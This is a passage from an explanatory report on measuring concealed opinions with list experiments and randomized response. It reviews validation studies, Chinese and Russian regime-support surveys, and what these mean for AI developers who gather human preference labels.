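None of these makes people pay attention. Agerberg and Tannenberg (2021), in *Dealing with measurement error in list experiments*, discuss a proposal to add a placebo, a statement that must be false, to the short list so that both lists have the same length. People who answer at random then give the same count, on average, in both groups. If 14% of people answer at random and the true share is 5%, the placebo changes the estimate from 11% to 4%, which is much closer. But if the true share is 65%, the placebo changes the estimate from 63% to 56%, so it makes the estimate worse when the view is common.

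### Thirty years of comparisons

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment up to the end of 2017, published or not. They found 487 in 154 papers and analysed the 264 that included a direct question for comparison and covered a subject on which researchers expected false answers. The table shows the average direct answer minus the average list answer, using corrected figures from the *Errata* where available.

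| Subject | Studies | Direct minus list, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14.2 | 7 to 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Vote buying | 19 | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Voter turnout | 10 | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +3.8 | −2.4 to 9.5 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to 4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | 16 | −1.0 | −8 to 6 |

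The question about criticising the government most resembles the second row. Much of the evidence on authoritarian regimes comes from China and Russia, which the next section covers. The studies behind the averages also differ widely. Blair and colleagues estimate that the true bias in a new study of support for authoritarian regimes could lie anywhere from −14 to +42 points.

The small figures for prejudice surprised the researchers. Either people admit their prejudices when asked directly, or they don't trust the list enough to reveal them there. Comparing direct answers with list results can't distinguish these explanations.

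Other reviews also find that lists tend to produce higher figures for sensitive items. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* combines 246 results from 54 studies and finds that people are 8.9 points more likely to select a sensitive item on a list than in a direct question. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* concludes that the method is generally workable but not yet reliable enough. *Meta-Analysis of Experimental Studies on the Performance of the Item Count Technique* (Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler, 2019) presents an earlier stage of that project, which covered 303 comparisons from 89 papers.

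Researchers disagree about how often the assumptions hold. Blair and colleagues ran Blair and Imai's test on the 166 experiments for which they had enough data, and 160 passed, though they warn that experiments that failed may not have been published. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) allows for untruthful answers in its own test and finds violations in most of the applications it examines. It also proposes a rival method, so its findings call for some caution. The high pass rate is weak evidence too, because an experiment can pass the test and still give wrong results.

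### Checks against official records

That happened in the only two list experiments here that researchers could check person by person. Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, studied 3,455 people in New Zealand and 3,189 in London after the 2017 elections. They checked official records to see whether each person had voted, and found definite answers for nearly all the New Zealanders and about four in five Londoners. Both experiments passed the standard tests and gave estimates of non-voting that were higher than those from direct questions and closer to the true population rate, so most researchers would have concluded that the lists worked.

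Kuhn and Vivyan then calculated the list estimate of non-voting separately for voters and non-voters. A perfect list experiment would give 0% for voters and 100% for non-voters.

| | New Zealand, direct | New Zealand, list | London, direct | London, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters wrongly measured as non-voters | 0.2% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Non-voters wrongly measured as voters | 29% | 39% | 27% | 43% |

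The lists gave higher figures because they misclassified voters, while non-voters seem to have been no more honest. The second row is imprecise because the New Zealand sample had only 186 non-voters. The share of people classified correctly was 7 points lower with the lists in New Zealand and 8 points lower in London. This undermines the usual assumption in reading the reviews above, that a higher figure for an embarrassing behaviour is more truthful.

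Carelessness seems to explain much of the error. Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that between 7% and 14% of respondents answered the lists carelessly. In London, the list performed much worse among people who had answered unusually fast and couldn't recall the first or last statement than among everyone else.

*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2015) tested list experiments on a more sensitive subject, a 2011 Mississippi vote on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In the 19 counties studied, 65.3% voted against the amendment. Among voters who told telephone interviewers how they had voted, only 40% said they had opposed it. The list experiment gave an estimate of 43.8%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 57%, so it removed very little of the error. Randomized response, covered in a later section, came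 much closer to the actual result.

This list failed Blair and Imai's test. About 5% of the long-list group agreed with all five statements, but only 2% of the short-list group agreed with all four. Rosenfeld and colleagues couldn't explain why, and the problem may partly explain the poor result. They had also picked counties where they expected people to hide their votes, so the direct question's error isn't typical in size.

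Neither study concerns people who are afraid of their government, and fear could change whether a list removes more error than it adds. If a list removed all fear but 14% of people answered it at random, it would misclassify about 7% of the sample. In New Zealand, only about 2% of the sample falsely claimed to have voted, so the list had little to correct. In the first section's example, 18% of the sample hid their preference, so a list could help much more there. But Kuhn and Vivyan expect more careless answers where people have less education, and many surveys under authoritarian governments would face that problem.

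### When the direct question is the better choice

A direct question can be biased and still come closer to the truth than a list. Statisticians measure total error by combining the bias with the standard error:

$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{standard error}^2}$$

With 2,000 respondents, the list in the example has a standard error of 4.0 points and, if its assumptions hold, no bias. A direct question with a bias of 3 points has a standard error of 1.1 and a total error of 3.2, so it is the better choice. If its bias is 10 points, its total error is just over 10 and the list is much better. According to the *Errata*, the list is better when the direct question's bias exceeds 3.9 points with 2,000 respondents or 5.6 points with 1,000. In 98 of the 264 experiments that Blair and colleagues reviewed, the direct question was probably closer to the truth.

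In a country with 50 respondents, a list would be more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question were more than about 25 points off. Even the average bias of 14.2 points for support for authoritarian regimes is smaller than that, and a list would need about 150 respondents to be more accurate. However, combining countries reduces noise but not a shared bias. With 20 such countries, the list's standard error would fall from about 25 points to 6, while the combined direct answer would still be 14 points off. A project that reports only a combined figure might therefore choose a list, even though a direct question would be more accurate for each country alone.

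Newer methods may make this choice easier. In *Unbiased and Accurate*, Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025) tested a "ballot-bag" survey in Egypt, where people misreport irregular migration when asked directly. The survey's estimates were close to those from a list experiment and much more precise.

### A group's share, but no one's ranking

A count of three doesn't show which statements a person accepted, so a developer can't turn it into a preference label. Ahlquist discusses regression methods that combine the counts with facts such as age to give each respondent a probability of holding the sensitive view. But this probability is a prediction about people who resemble the respondent. The methods also depend heavily on the few people who report accepting none or all of the statements, and assume that those people answered truthfully, so a few careless answers can badly distort the estimates.

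A developer could add "response A is better than response B" to the list as the fifth statement. If the estimate is 65%, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of +0.62, but with the margin of 7.9 points, the gap could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.99. This estimate requires 2,000 people for one pair of responses, whereas about 17 people worked on each prompt in OpenAI's study. Ranking four responses would require six lists, one for each pair, and the results would still not show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

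List experiments work better for votes on principles, because a developer may need to know only what share of people agree with each principle. But Collective Constitutional AI favoured statements with support across different groups of voters, and the counts from a list experiment would not be enough to sort people into those groups.

List experiments may be most practical for auditing a few sensitive prompts. In the first section's example, a good list experiment with 2,000 people would usually reveal the hidden 60–40 majority for response A, but a 55–45 majority would need about 5,000 people just to reduce the margin of error to 5 points. The developer could then adjust the reward model to match the estimate for that prompt, but they still wouldn't know which labels were false, or what the people who gave false labels privately wanted on any other prompt.

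## What list experiments found in China and Russia

Surveys in authoritarian countries often report that nearly everyone supports the leadership. Researchers have tested such answers with list experiments in China and Russia, and usually found less support than they did with direct questions. They disagree about how much of the difference is due to fear. The questions were about leaders, governments and a war rather than chatbots, but a developer who wants to use survey answers from such countries has little better evidence of how much respondents misstate their views.

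### How much support the lists removed in China

The political scientist Wenfang Tang added a list experiment to the Chinese part of the World Values Survey in 2012–13, which used face-to-face interviews with a nationally representative sample. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that 92% said they trusted the central government when asked directly, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 88%.

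Online surveys found larger gaps. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran four list experiments on standard measures of support for the regime and found 16 to 22 points more support with direct questions than with lists. Nicholson and Huang cite a 25-point gap in confidence in the central government from the version published in 2019, and a 28-point gap in trust in national leaders from another online study. Dai (2014) also found self-censorship in a list experiment in Beijing.

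Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 adults online between April and June 2018, just after China had removed the term limit for its president. They set quotas to match the country's internet users, and weighted the answers because the sample was still younger and better educated. One group said how many of four kinds of people they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group's list also included the central government, and a third group's included the local government. In the list about the term limit, the harmless items were bike sharing, smoking, restrictions on celebrating Western holidays, and sending children to study abroad.

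Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] in Surveys?*, asked about China's leader and system of government. A market research firm ran two online surveys for them, in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people and quotas for age, gender, income and province. Respondents first answered direct questions, then counted statements on lists with three harmless items.

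The newest and largest study, *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026), analysed a face-to-face list experiment from a 2015 national household survey. The 12,156 respondents reported how many groups on a list they trusted. Every list included doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and some also included county or district officials. The direct answers come from a different national survey in 2014, limited to the same 74 prefectures, which asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 10. The study counted a rating of 6 or more as trust.

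| Study | Question | Direct | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li and colleagues, 2014–15 | Trust in county or district officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14.4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in the local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
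| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% | 25–29 |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

Some of these figures are very imprecise. The 95% interval for trust in the local government extends below 50%, so its margin of error is at least 17 points and the 5.3-point gap could be due to chance. The interval for the term limit also includes 50%, so Nicholson and Huang conclude only that they found no evidence of majority support for removing the limit. Li and colleagues had many more respondents, and their list estimate has a margin of error of 5 points.

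The direct figure for the term limit excludes people who said they neither supported nor opposed removing it. The list experiment estimated that 44.2% of them supported removal. Nicholson and Huang interpret this as quiet opposition, but an estimate that close to 50% is weak evidence for that interpretation.

### Why the Chinese results differ

Much of the variation probably comes from differences between the questions, since Nicholson and Huang's gaps range from 5 to 23 points among the same people in the same weeks. The term limit concerned one leader's hold on power, and anyone who objected to its removal would almost certainly have known the risk.

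Tang's small gap may also reflect a list that gave people too little protection. Carter and colleagues point out that others could check some of its harmless statements, such as attending a sports match once a week, and that the list suffered from floor and ceiling effects. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also seen respondents count items on their fingers. If people hid their views on the list as well, the list and the direct question would agree even though both were wrong. But face-to-face lists can produce larger gaps, such as the 14.4 points in Li and colleagues' study. That gap depends partly on the cut-off of 6, since counting a rating of 5 as trust would have raised the direct figure.

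Opinions and fears may have changed too. Nicholson and Huang suggest that trust fell somewhat between 2012 and 2018 and that the question became more sensitive. But the surveys also moved online, so nobody can separate the effect of time from the effect of the survey method.

Carter and colleagues asked whether fear kept people from protesting. In June, 64% of respondents said directly that they would not protest against the government. When asked to choose a reason, 92% of those people chose support for the government's policies and 8% chose fear of the consequences. The list experiment suggested that nearly 40% would not protest because they were afraid.

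The 8% and 40% figures aren't fully comparable. The 8% is a share of those who would not protest, or about 5% of the whole sample, while the 40% is a share of everyone. The direct question also made people choose between fear and support, but someone who supported the government could still agree with the statement on the list.

Careless counting, which pulls list estimates towards 50%, could explain part of the pattern. Every estimate in this study moved that way, with support falling and fear rising. About half the respondents gave a list count that didn't match their direct answers about three harmless subjects (hiking, travel and city life). If half the sample had answered the sensitive lists at random, support for Xi would have fallen from 95% to about 73% and fear would have risen from 5% to about 28%, even if nobody had hidden their views. The actual changes were larger, and Carter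 and colleagues report that excluding inattentive respondents made no substantive difference, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Putin, Castro and Brezhnev

In Russia, Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter checked whether the method itself was lowering the figures. They describe the results in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, a 2022 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, interviewed nationally representative samples of about 1,600 people each for them in January and March 2015.

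Half the respondents saw the names of three party leaders, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and gave the number whose activities they generally supported. The other half saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added. In January, the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which put Putin's support at 81%, compared with 86% when respondents were asked directly. A second version, which replaced the party leaders with the past leaders Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, gave 79%. In March, the two versions gave 80% and 79%, compared with 88% from the direct question. Each list estimate had a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so chance could explain most of these gaps.

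Frye and his co-authors then ran a list experiment about Fidel Castro, whom Russians have little reason to lie about. His support was 60% when people were asked directly and 9 points lower in the list experiment. They attributed this gap to "artificial deflation", a tendency to undercount the items on longer lists. Since the gaps for Putin were no bigger, they concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

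They returned to the question between November 2020 and June 2021. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the authorities arrested him when he came home in January 2021. Putin's direct approval had fallen to 63%, and the lists put it between 40% and 54% in the first three surveys. On their own, these figures would suggest that many Russians had become afraid to criticise him. But the gaps for harmless figures had grown as well:

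| Politician, 2021 | Direct | List, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, March | 63% | 40% (30–50) and 44% (36–53) |
| Putin, June | 69% | 46% (36–56) and 48% (38–57) |
| Castro, March | 56% | 34% (25–44) |
| Brezhnev, June | 61% | 39% (30–47) |
| Pavel Grudinin, a former presidential candidate, June | 30% | 18% (10–26) |
| Navalny, February | 20% | 21% (12–31) and 15% (8–23) |
| Navalny, March | 22% | 23% (15–30) |

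Estimated support for Castro and for Brezhnev was 22 points lower in the list experiments than in direct questions, and support for Putin was 19 to 23 points lower in the same months. Subtracting the Castro gap from Putin's largest March gap leaves 1 point, with a margin of about 14 points either way. The data are compatible with almost no one overstating their support for Putin out of fear, but also with one Russian in seven falsely claiming to support him.

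The results for Navalny make it hard to believe that all the lists were accurate. If they were, Russians were exaggerating their fondness for Brezhnev while speaking honestly about an opposition leader whom the state had just jailed. If the lists undercounted everyone, Navalny's real support was well above 20% and many of his supporters were hiding it. The PONARS Eurasia memo also raises the possibility that undercounting varies by politician, in which case these lists can't establish anyone's popularity.

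Random answers don't explain the undercounting. They would pull Castro's 56% towards 50% rather than down to 34%, and would raise Grudinin's 30% rather than lower it. Frye and his co-authors don't know the cause. Between the two rounds, interviewers switched from paper to tablets, and Levada took over assigning people to groups. In a related project with online samples, the list instead overstated support for Putin.

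In a later article with data up to mid-2022, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was, on balance, roughly as popular as the polls suggested. If they had ignored the placebo results, their list experiments would have put his popularity 10 to 20 points lower.

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, reported a list experiment about six weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. People said how many of four things they supported: monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage, state measures to prevent abortion, and the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. In an online sample of 3,000 Russians, support for the war was 71% when people were asked directly and 61% when estimated from the list experiment. People who got their news mainly from television hid their views more than others did.

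The 10-point gap is about the same size as the one that undercounting alone produced for Castro in 2015. If this online list instead overstated support, more people were hiding opposition than the gap suggests. Either way, the list results suggest that a majority of the sample supported the war, at least in its first weeks.

More recent polls show that direct answers can move just as far. Postsocialism's *Total Recall?* (2026), a blog essay sceptical of Russian polling, reports that Putin's approval fell from around 85% at the end of 2025 to 67.8% in early April 2026. The analysis site Re: Russia describes his rating as an "authoritarian artefact" that tends to be either between 60% and 70% or between 80% and 90%, and attributes even the lower range to the way authoritarian rule shapes the media and public debate. A fall this large means that fear doesn't keep the answers fixed. But Kuran's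 theory predicts such a fall whether people change their minds or only notice others starting to complain, so the polls can't show which happened.

### Is a list estimate too high or too low?

Carter and colleagues treat their list estimates as an upper bound on support for the Chinese government. They argue that some people fear online surveillance too much to answer honestly even in a list experiment, so true support must be lower. Their evidence is that list support was highest for the statement that named Xi and lowest for the one about the system of government. But the direct answers fall in the same order, and people may simply like Xi more than the system.

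A better argument for an upper bound comes from the list that named Xi. Its harmless statements were "I eat out everyday", "Being frugal is a virtue" and "I love being close to nature". Most people would probably agree with the last two and reject the first. Someone who had also seen Xi's name would then come close to admitting opposition by answering "two", so a cautious person would answer "three".

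The Russian placebos suggest instead that list estimates of support may be too low. The articles by Carter and colleagues and by Nicholson and Huang describe no such placebo. If undercounting had lowered the list estimates in China by 22 points, as it did for the lists about Castro and Brezhnev, most of the gaps in the Chinese table would disappear.

However, undercounting can't explain why the list estimate of fear of protesting was so much higher than the direct one, because it would have lowered that estimate too. If undercounting made the Chinese support estimates too low, the true share of people afraid to protest should also be higher than the estimated 40%. Careless answers are a better objection, since they would lower the support estimates and raise the fear estimate.

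The two errors can also occur together and may not cancel out. It seems safest to say that some people in China overstate their support by an amount that depends heavily on the question, and that a list estimate without a placebo is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Who hides the most

Comparisons between groups can be misleading when some groups hide their views more than others. In the June survey by Carter and colleagues, members of ethnic minorities were about 5 points more likely than Han Chinese, the country's large majority, to say directly that they supported Xi. In the list experiment, Han respondents were about 20 points more supportive than minorities. Minorities face more repression, so they have more reason to overstate their support.

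The evidence for that reversal is weaker than it looks. In November, Han respondents were already slightly more likely to express support when asked directly. The figures for minorities also come from only about 200 people per survey, split between the two list groups.

When asked directly, party members and university graduates reported about the same level of support as everyone else. In the list estimates, party members were about 10 points more supportive than non-members, and graduates were 10 to 20 points more supportive than people who left school after early middle school. This implies that non-members and less educated people are more likely to hide a lack of support when asked directly.

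Other studies suggest the opposite. Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in the government, while those with low incomes did not. Li and colleagues reviewed four earlier studies and found conflicting results for age and party membership. Better-off and better-educated people tended to give false answers, while poorer and less educated people tended to refuse to answer, perhaps because some didn't understand the question.

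Nicholson and Huang also tested whether respondents misreported their views to make a good impression rather than out of fear. They asked respondents how much they adjusted their behaviour to impress others. Those who said they did this most also overstated their trust in the central government most. This trait made no significant difference for the local government or the term limit. The results suggest that some of the overstated trust reflects social desirability bias rather than fear.

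Such differences can create false findings about policy. In the direct answers that Li and colleagues analysed, people with public health insurance or a pension trusted local officials more, suggesting that welfare spending had increased their trust. These associations disappeared in the list data. Comparing the same people over time brought the direct results closer to the list results, provided that each person falsifies to the same degree every time. Matching similar people did not bring them close enough.

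The same error could mislead an AI developer who looks for rules that different groups accept, as Collective Constitutional AI did. Suppose half of urban and half of rural respondents privately want an AI assistant to help users criticise the government. If 20% of all urban respondents and 5% of all rural respondents hide this view, the survey will show 30% support in cities and 45% in the countryside. The developer would wrongly conclude that the two groups disagree.

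### Surveillance and social credit

China's social credit system rewards and punishes people according to official assessments of how trustworthy they are. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that almost 80% of citizens support it in opinion surveys. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) used an online survey to compare attitudes to social credit, facial recognition and contact-tracing apps in China, Germany, the United States and Britain, and found a small but significant group of doubters that earlier work had overlooked. Both findings come from direct questions, so some respondents may have concealed their doubts.

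Some support also seems to depend on people's lack of information. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, told some of 750 Chinese college students about the system's potential for repression, and their support fell significantly. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a 2025 study based on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital control had a similar effect, which was stronger for surveillance than for censorship.

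Fear alone does not easily explain these results. A frightened person should become more careful about criticising a system after learning that the state uses it to punish people, but the respondents became more critical. At least some of them must have been willing to answer honestly. Before they received the information, a list experiment might have found that their support was sincere. Even when their answers are private, people may support a technology without knowing what it does.

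In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) examined how surveillance affects survey answers. He recruited 5,025 people in Kazakhstan through social media advertisements in November 2023. Some read that the government could access information about their online activity, others read that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read only standard instructions. All then said whether political protest, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were justified.

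The reminder about surveillance made people 3.3 percentage points more likely to choose "prefer not to answer". The effect was 6.1 points among those who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who didn't. The share who said the invasion was not justified fell by about 4 points, while the share who said it was justified barely changed, though the effect on answers to this question was only marginally significant. If the effect is real, cautious respondents mostly withheld critical answers, which made the remaining answers look more favourable to Russia.

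The promise of encryption had no detectable effect. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. The survey also paid people through their phone numbers, which may have undermined the promise because Kazakhstan requires everyone to register SIM cards with an ID. An AI developer who recruits and pays people the same way is unlikely to reassure them with a paragraph about encryption.

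Karpa also cites survey figures in which 60.6% of people in China and 31.6% in Kazakhstan said the government should probably or definitely have the right to monitor all emails and other online communication. Some of that difference may be real, but Karpa's reading of earlier studies suggests that people in China falsify their preferences more. If so, the difference in private opinion is smaller than these figures show.

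### From leaders to chatbots

Most questions about AI behaviour are much less dangerous to answer than a question about Xi or Putin. A respondent in Beijing has no obvious reason to lie about whether a chatbot should give short answers. Fear is more likely to distort answers when people can guess which answer the government wants, for example on whether a chatbot should discuss banned historical events, help organise a protest or report users to the police.

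The Chinese results don't provide a standard correction for questions in between. Suppose 70% of Chinese respondents say directly that an AI assistant should refuse to help users criticise officials. If this question is as sensitive as trust in the local government was in 2018, about 65% privately hold that view, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives refusal a reward advantage of +0.62. If it is as sensitive as the presidential term limit, only about 47% do, and the advantage becomes −0.12, so a developer who used this correction would train the model to help rather than refuse.

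They would therefore need a list experiment on the AI question and a placebo. The placebo could ask whether an assistant should give distances in kilometres, both directly and as the extra item on a second list. If the list estimate for the placebo also falls well below the direct answer, people are probably undercounting list items rather than hiding their views. Subtracting the placebo gap from the gap on the AI question would give a fairer estimate of fear, but with 2,000 people answering both lists, the margin of error would grow from 7.9 points to about 11. The subtraction also works only if people undercount both lists equally, and in Russia they may not have.

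## Randomized response in surveys

List experiments hide each person's opinion in a count, and the Russian placebos suggest that people can miscount even when they have nothing to hide. Randomized response requires no counting. Each person answers one yes-or-no question, but a coin, die or spinner that only they can see partly determines the answer. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed the method for people who evade questions because they are modest, afraid of seeming bigoted, or unwilling to tell a stranger their secrets.

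### Warner's spinner

Suppose again that a developer wants to know what share of adults think an AI assistant should help users criticise their government. Each respondent gets a spinner that lands on "agree" 70% of the time and "disagree" 30% of the time. They spin it where the interviewer can't see, and say only whether the result matches their opinion. People who agree will therefore say "yes" 70% of the time, and people who disagree will say "yes" 30% of the time.

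Call the true share who agree π and the chance of landing on "agree" *p*. The share of "yes" answers, λ, should be

$$\lambda = p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)$$

The researcher observes λ and knows *p*, so they can solve for π:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\lambda-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If 56% say "yes", the estimate is (0.56 − 0.30)/0.40, or 65%.

Dividing by 0.40 also makes every sampling error 2.5 times as large. The estimate's variance is λ(1 − λ)/(2*p* − 1)² divided by the number of respondents. That fraction is 0.56 × 0.44/0.16 = 1.54 here, compared with 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so the spinner needs about 6.8 times as many people for the same precision. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error is 5.4 points, still smaller than the 7.9 points for the simple list experiment.

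A single "yes" reveals something about the person who gave it. Out of 1,000 respondents, 560 would say "yes", and 455 of those would agree. Anyone who saw a "yes" could raise their estimate of the chance that the respondent agrees from 65% to 81%. A "no" would lower it to 44%. If only 5% of the population held the view, a "yes" would raise the estimate from 5% to just 11%. The respondent can always attribute the answer to the spinner, but that may not protect them from an official who acts on suspicion.

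Researchers can give respondents more privacy by moving *p* towards 50%, but at 50% the answers contain no information about individuals or the population. The table assumes a true share of 65%.

| Chance of landing on "agree" | Chance that someone who says "yes" agrees | Margin of error with 2,000 people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 10.9 |
| 70% | 81% | 5.4 |
| 80% | 88% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 94% | 2.7 |
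| 100% (direct question) | 100% | 2.1 |

Warner compared the two methods for a range of lying rates. One case matches the first section's example, in which 60% prefer response A and 30% of them deny it. With 1,000 respondents and *p* at 0.7, the spinner's average squared error is about a twentieth of the direct question's. But the comparison assumes that everyone who uses the spinner tells the truth. Warner called whether they would "primarily an empirical question" and offered no data on it.

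### Forced answers and mothers' birthdays

Later researchers looked for designs that people would find easier. In forced response, a respondent might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it shows a one, say "no" if it shows a six, and otherwise answer honestly. If 65% agree with the statement about criticising the government, 60% will say "yes", because a sixth of the sample must say it and so will 65% of the two thirds who answer honestly. The researcher recovers the 65% by subtracting the forced sixth from the 60% and dividing by two thirds.

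The instructions are simple, but someone who rolls a one has to say "yes" even if it is false. Saying "no" is clearly safer, and *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) notes that distrustful people in some surveys have said "no" regardless of their instructions.

The crosswise model removes that option. Respondents read two statements, such as "an AI assistant should help users criticise their government" and "my mother was born in January, February or March". They then choose between "both or neither are true" and "only one is true". About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so the birthday replaces a spinner with *p* at 0.25, and the same formula applies. If 42.5% choose "both or neither", the estimate is again 65%. Nobody has to state a falsehood, and neither answer appears to admit a sensitive view.

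One answer is still more incriminating than the other. In this example, 85% of the people who choose "only one" agree with the sensitive statement, compared with 38% of those who choose "both or neither". Few respondents will work that out, which helps the researcher. Quatember (2018), in *A discussion of the two different aspects of privacy protection*, points out that a design's loss of precision depends on the actual protection it gives, while people's willingness to cooperate depends on the protection they think they have. A researcher can therefore lose precision by providing privacy that respondents don't notice.

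### The Mississippi vote

Randomized response has one striking success, in the Mississippi study described earlier. In the sampled counties, 65.3% of voters had opposed an anti-abortion amendment, but estimated opposition was only 40% from the direct question and 44% from the list experiment. Rosenfeld and colleagues also had 943 voters toss a coin twice and write down the results. After practising with the first toss, they were to say "yes" if the second came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Heads should have accounted for 50 points of this. The other 18.5 points would come from the half who tossed tails, which implies that 37% of voters had voted for the amendment and 63% against.

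About 13% refused to answer, compared with 19% who gave no answer to the direct question and about 2% who skipped the list. In samples of equal size, the coin method gave more precise estimates than the list. Two earlier studies had preferred lists to randomized response, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that neither checked its estimates against the true values.

Privacy does not easily explain this success, however. The coin could only force people to say "yes", the respectable answer. A voter who had opposed the amendment and tossed tails had to say "no", which revealed their vote. If the estimate is accurate because people answered truthfully, nearly all of these voters admitted an embarrassing vote without the coin's protection.

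Another possibility is that many people ignored the coin. Suppose people were no more honest than when asked directly. About 20% would say "no" if everyone followed the coin, and about 40% would if everyone ignored it. The survey's 31.5% would mean that a little over half ignored it.

The survey shows signs that some respondents had trouble with the instructions. When interviewers asked about the first toss, 65% of those who replied said heads, though among people aged 25 to 34 it was exactly half. Older and less educated respondents had somewhat more trouble, but 61% of college graduates also said heads. About 8% of respondents answered "no" to the practice question, even though everyone in the sample had voted and the correct answer was therefore "yes" whatever the coin showed. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that counties with more of these mistaken answers did not have higher estimates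 of opposition, which is some evidence that mistakes didn't produce the result. They also recalculated the estimate assuming that some people had said "heads" without tossing a coin. Estimated opposition fell to 54.9%, which was still much closer to the official figure than the estimate from the direct question.

### Catching cheats at dice

Comparing survey answers with an official total can't separate honest answers from mistakes that happen to cancel out. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) therefore used dice games in which they could measure cheating. They recruited 6,505 workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 6,152. Some workers privately predicted the roll of an online die, then rolled it and reported whether they had been right, for a bonus of $2. Individual cheats couldn't be identified, but only a sixth of people should have won, so the number of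 winners showed that about 25% had cheated. Other workers won the bonus by rolling a six. The software recorded those rolls, as the workers could have guessed, and only 5% cheated.

Each worker then answered a question about whether they had been honest, in one of four randomly assigned formats. One of these, the unrelated-question design, uses a private random digit to send some respondents to a harmless question instead of the sensitive one.

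| Format | Cheats who admitted it, prediction game | Estimated cheating, prediction game (true rate about 25%) | Estimated cheating, roll-a-six game (true rate about 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10% | under 5% | about 5% |
| Forced response | about 10% | under 5% | slightly below 0% |
| Unrelated question | 15% | under 5% | about 5% |
| Crosswise | 28% | about 15% | about 13% |

In the prediction game, no format classified more players correctly than the direct question, and the crosswise model classified the fewest correctly. The crosswise model seems to have done best if false positives are ignored, but it classified 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. Honest players were three quarters of the sample, so of the 15% of players it classified as cheats, about 8 percentage points were honest players and only 7 were real cheats.

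In the roll-a-six game, about 70% of cheats confessed when asked directly and, unexpectedly, fewer did so in the three randomized formats, though the differences could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that people who knew their lie could be exposed felt obliged to admit cheating when asked directly, and that randomization gave them cover to lie. A company that asks users about behaviour it can see in its own logs may face the same problem.

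These results are worse than older studies suggest. Höglinger and Jann cite a meta-analysis of studies from 1965 to 2000, mostly done in person or on paper, which found that randomized response was on average more accurate than direct questions. Newer online studies have mostly found no improvement over direct questions, and AI developers nearly always ask their questions online.

### People who won't say "yes"

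An estimate below zero is impossible if everyone follows the instructions. If nobody holds a view, a sixth of respondents should still say "yes" because they rolled a one. But if a quarter of those who rolled a one refuse to say "yes", only 12.5% of the sample says it, and the formula gives an estimate of −6%.

In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) investigated why people refuse to follow the technique's instructions. Across nine experiments, randomized response often gave lower estimates than direct questions, and several of its estimates were negative. Respondents worried that others would take an innocent "yes" for an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable, or when the researchers merely described it as desirable. A small design change that addressed this worry reduced the problem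 but did not eliminate it.

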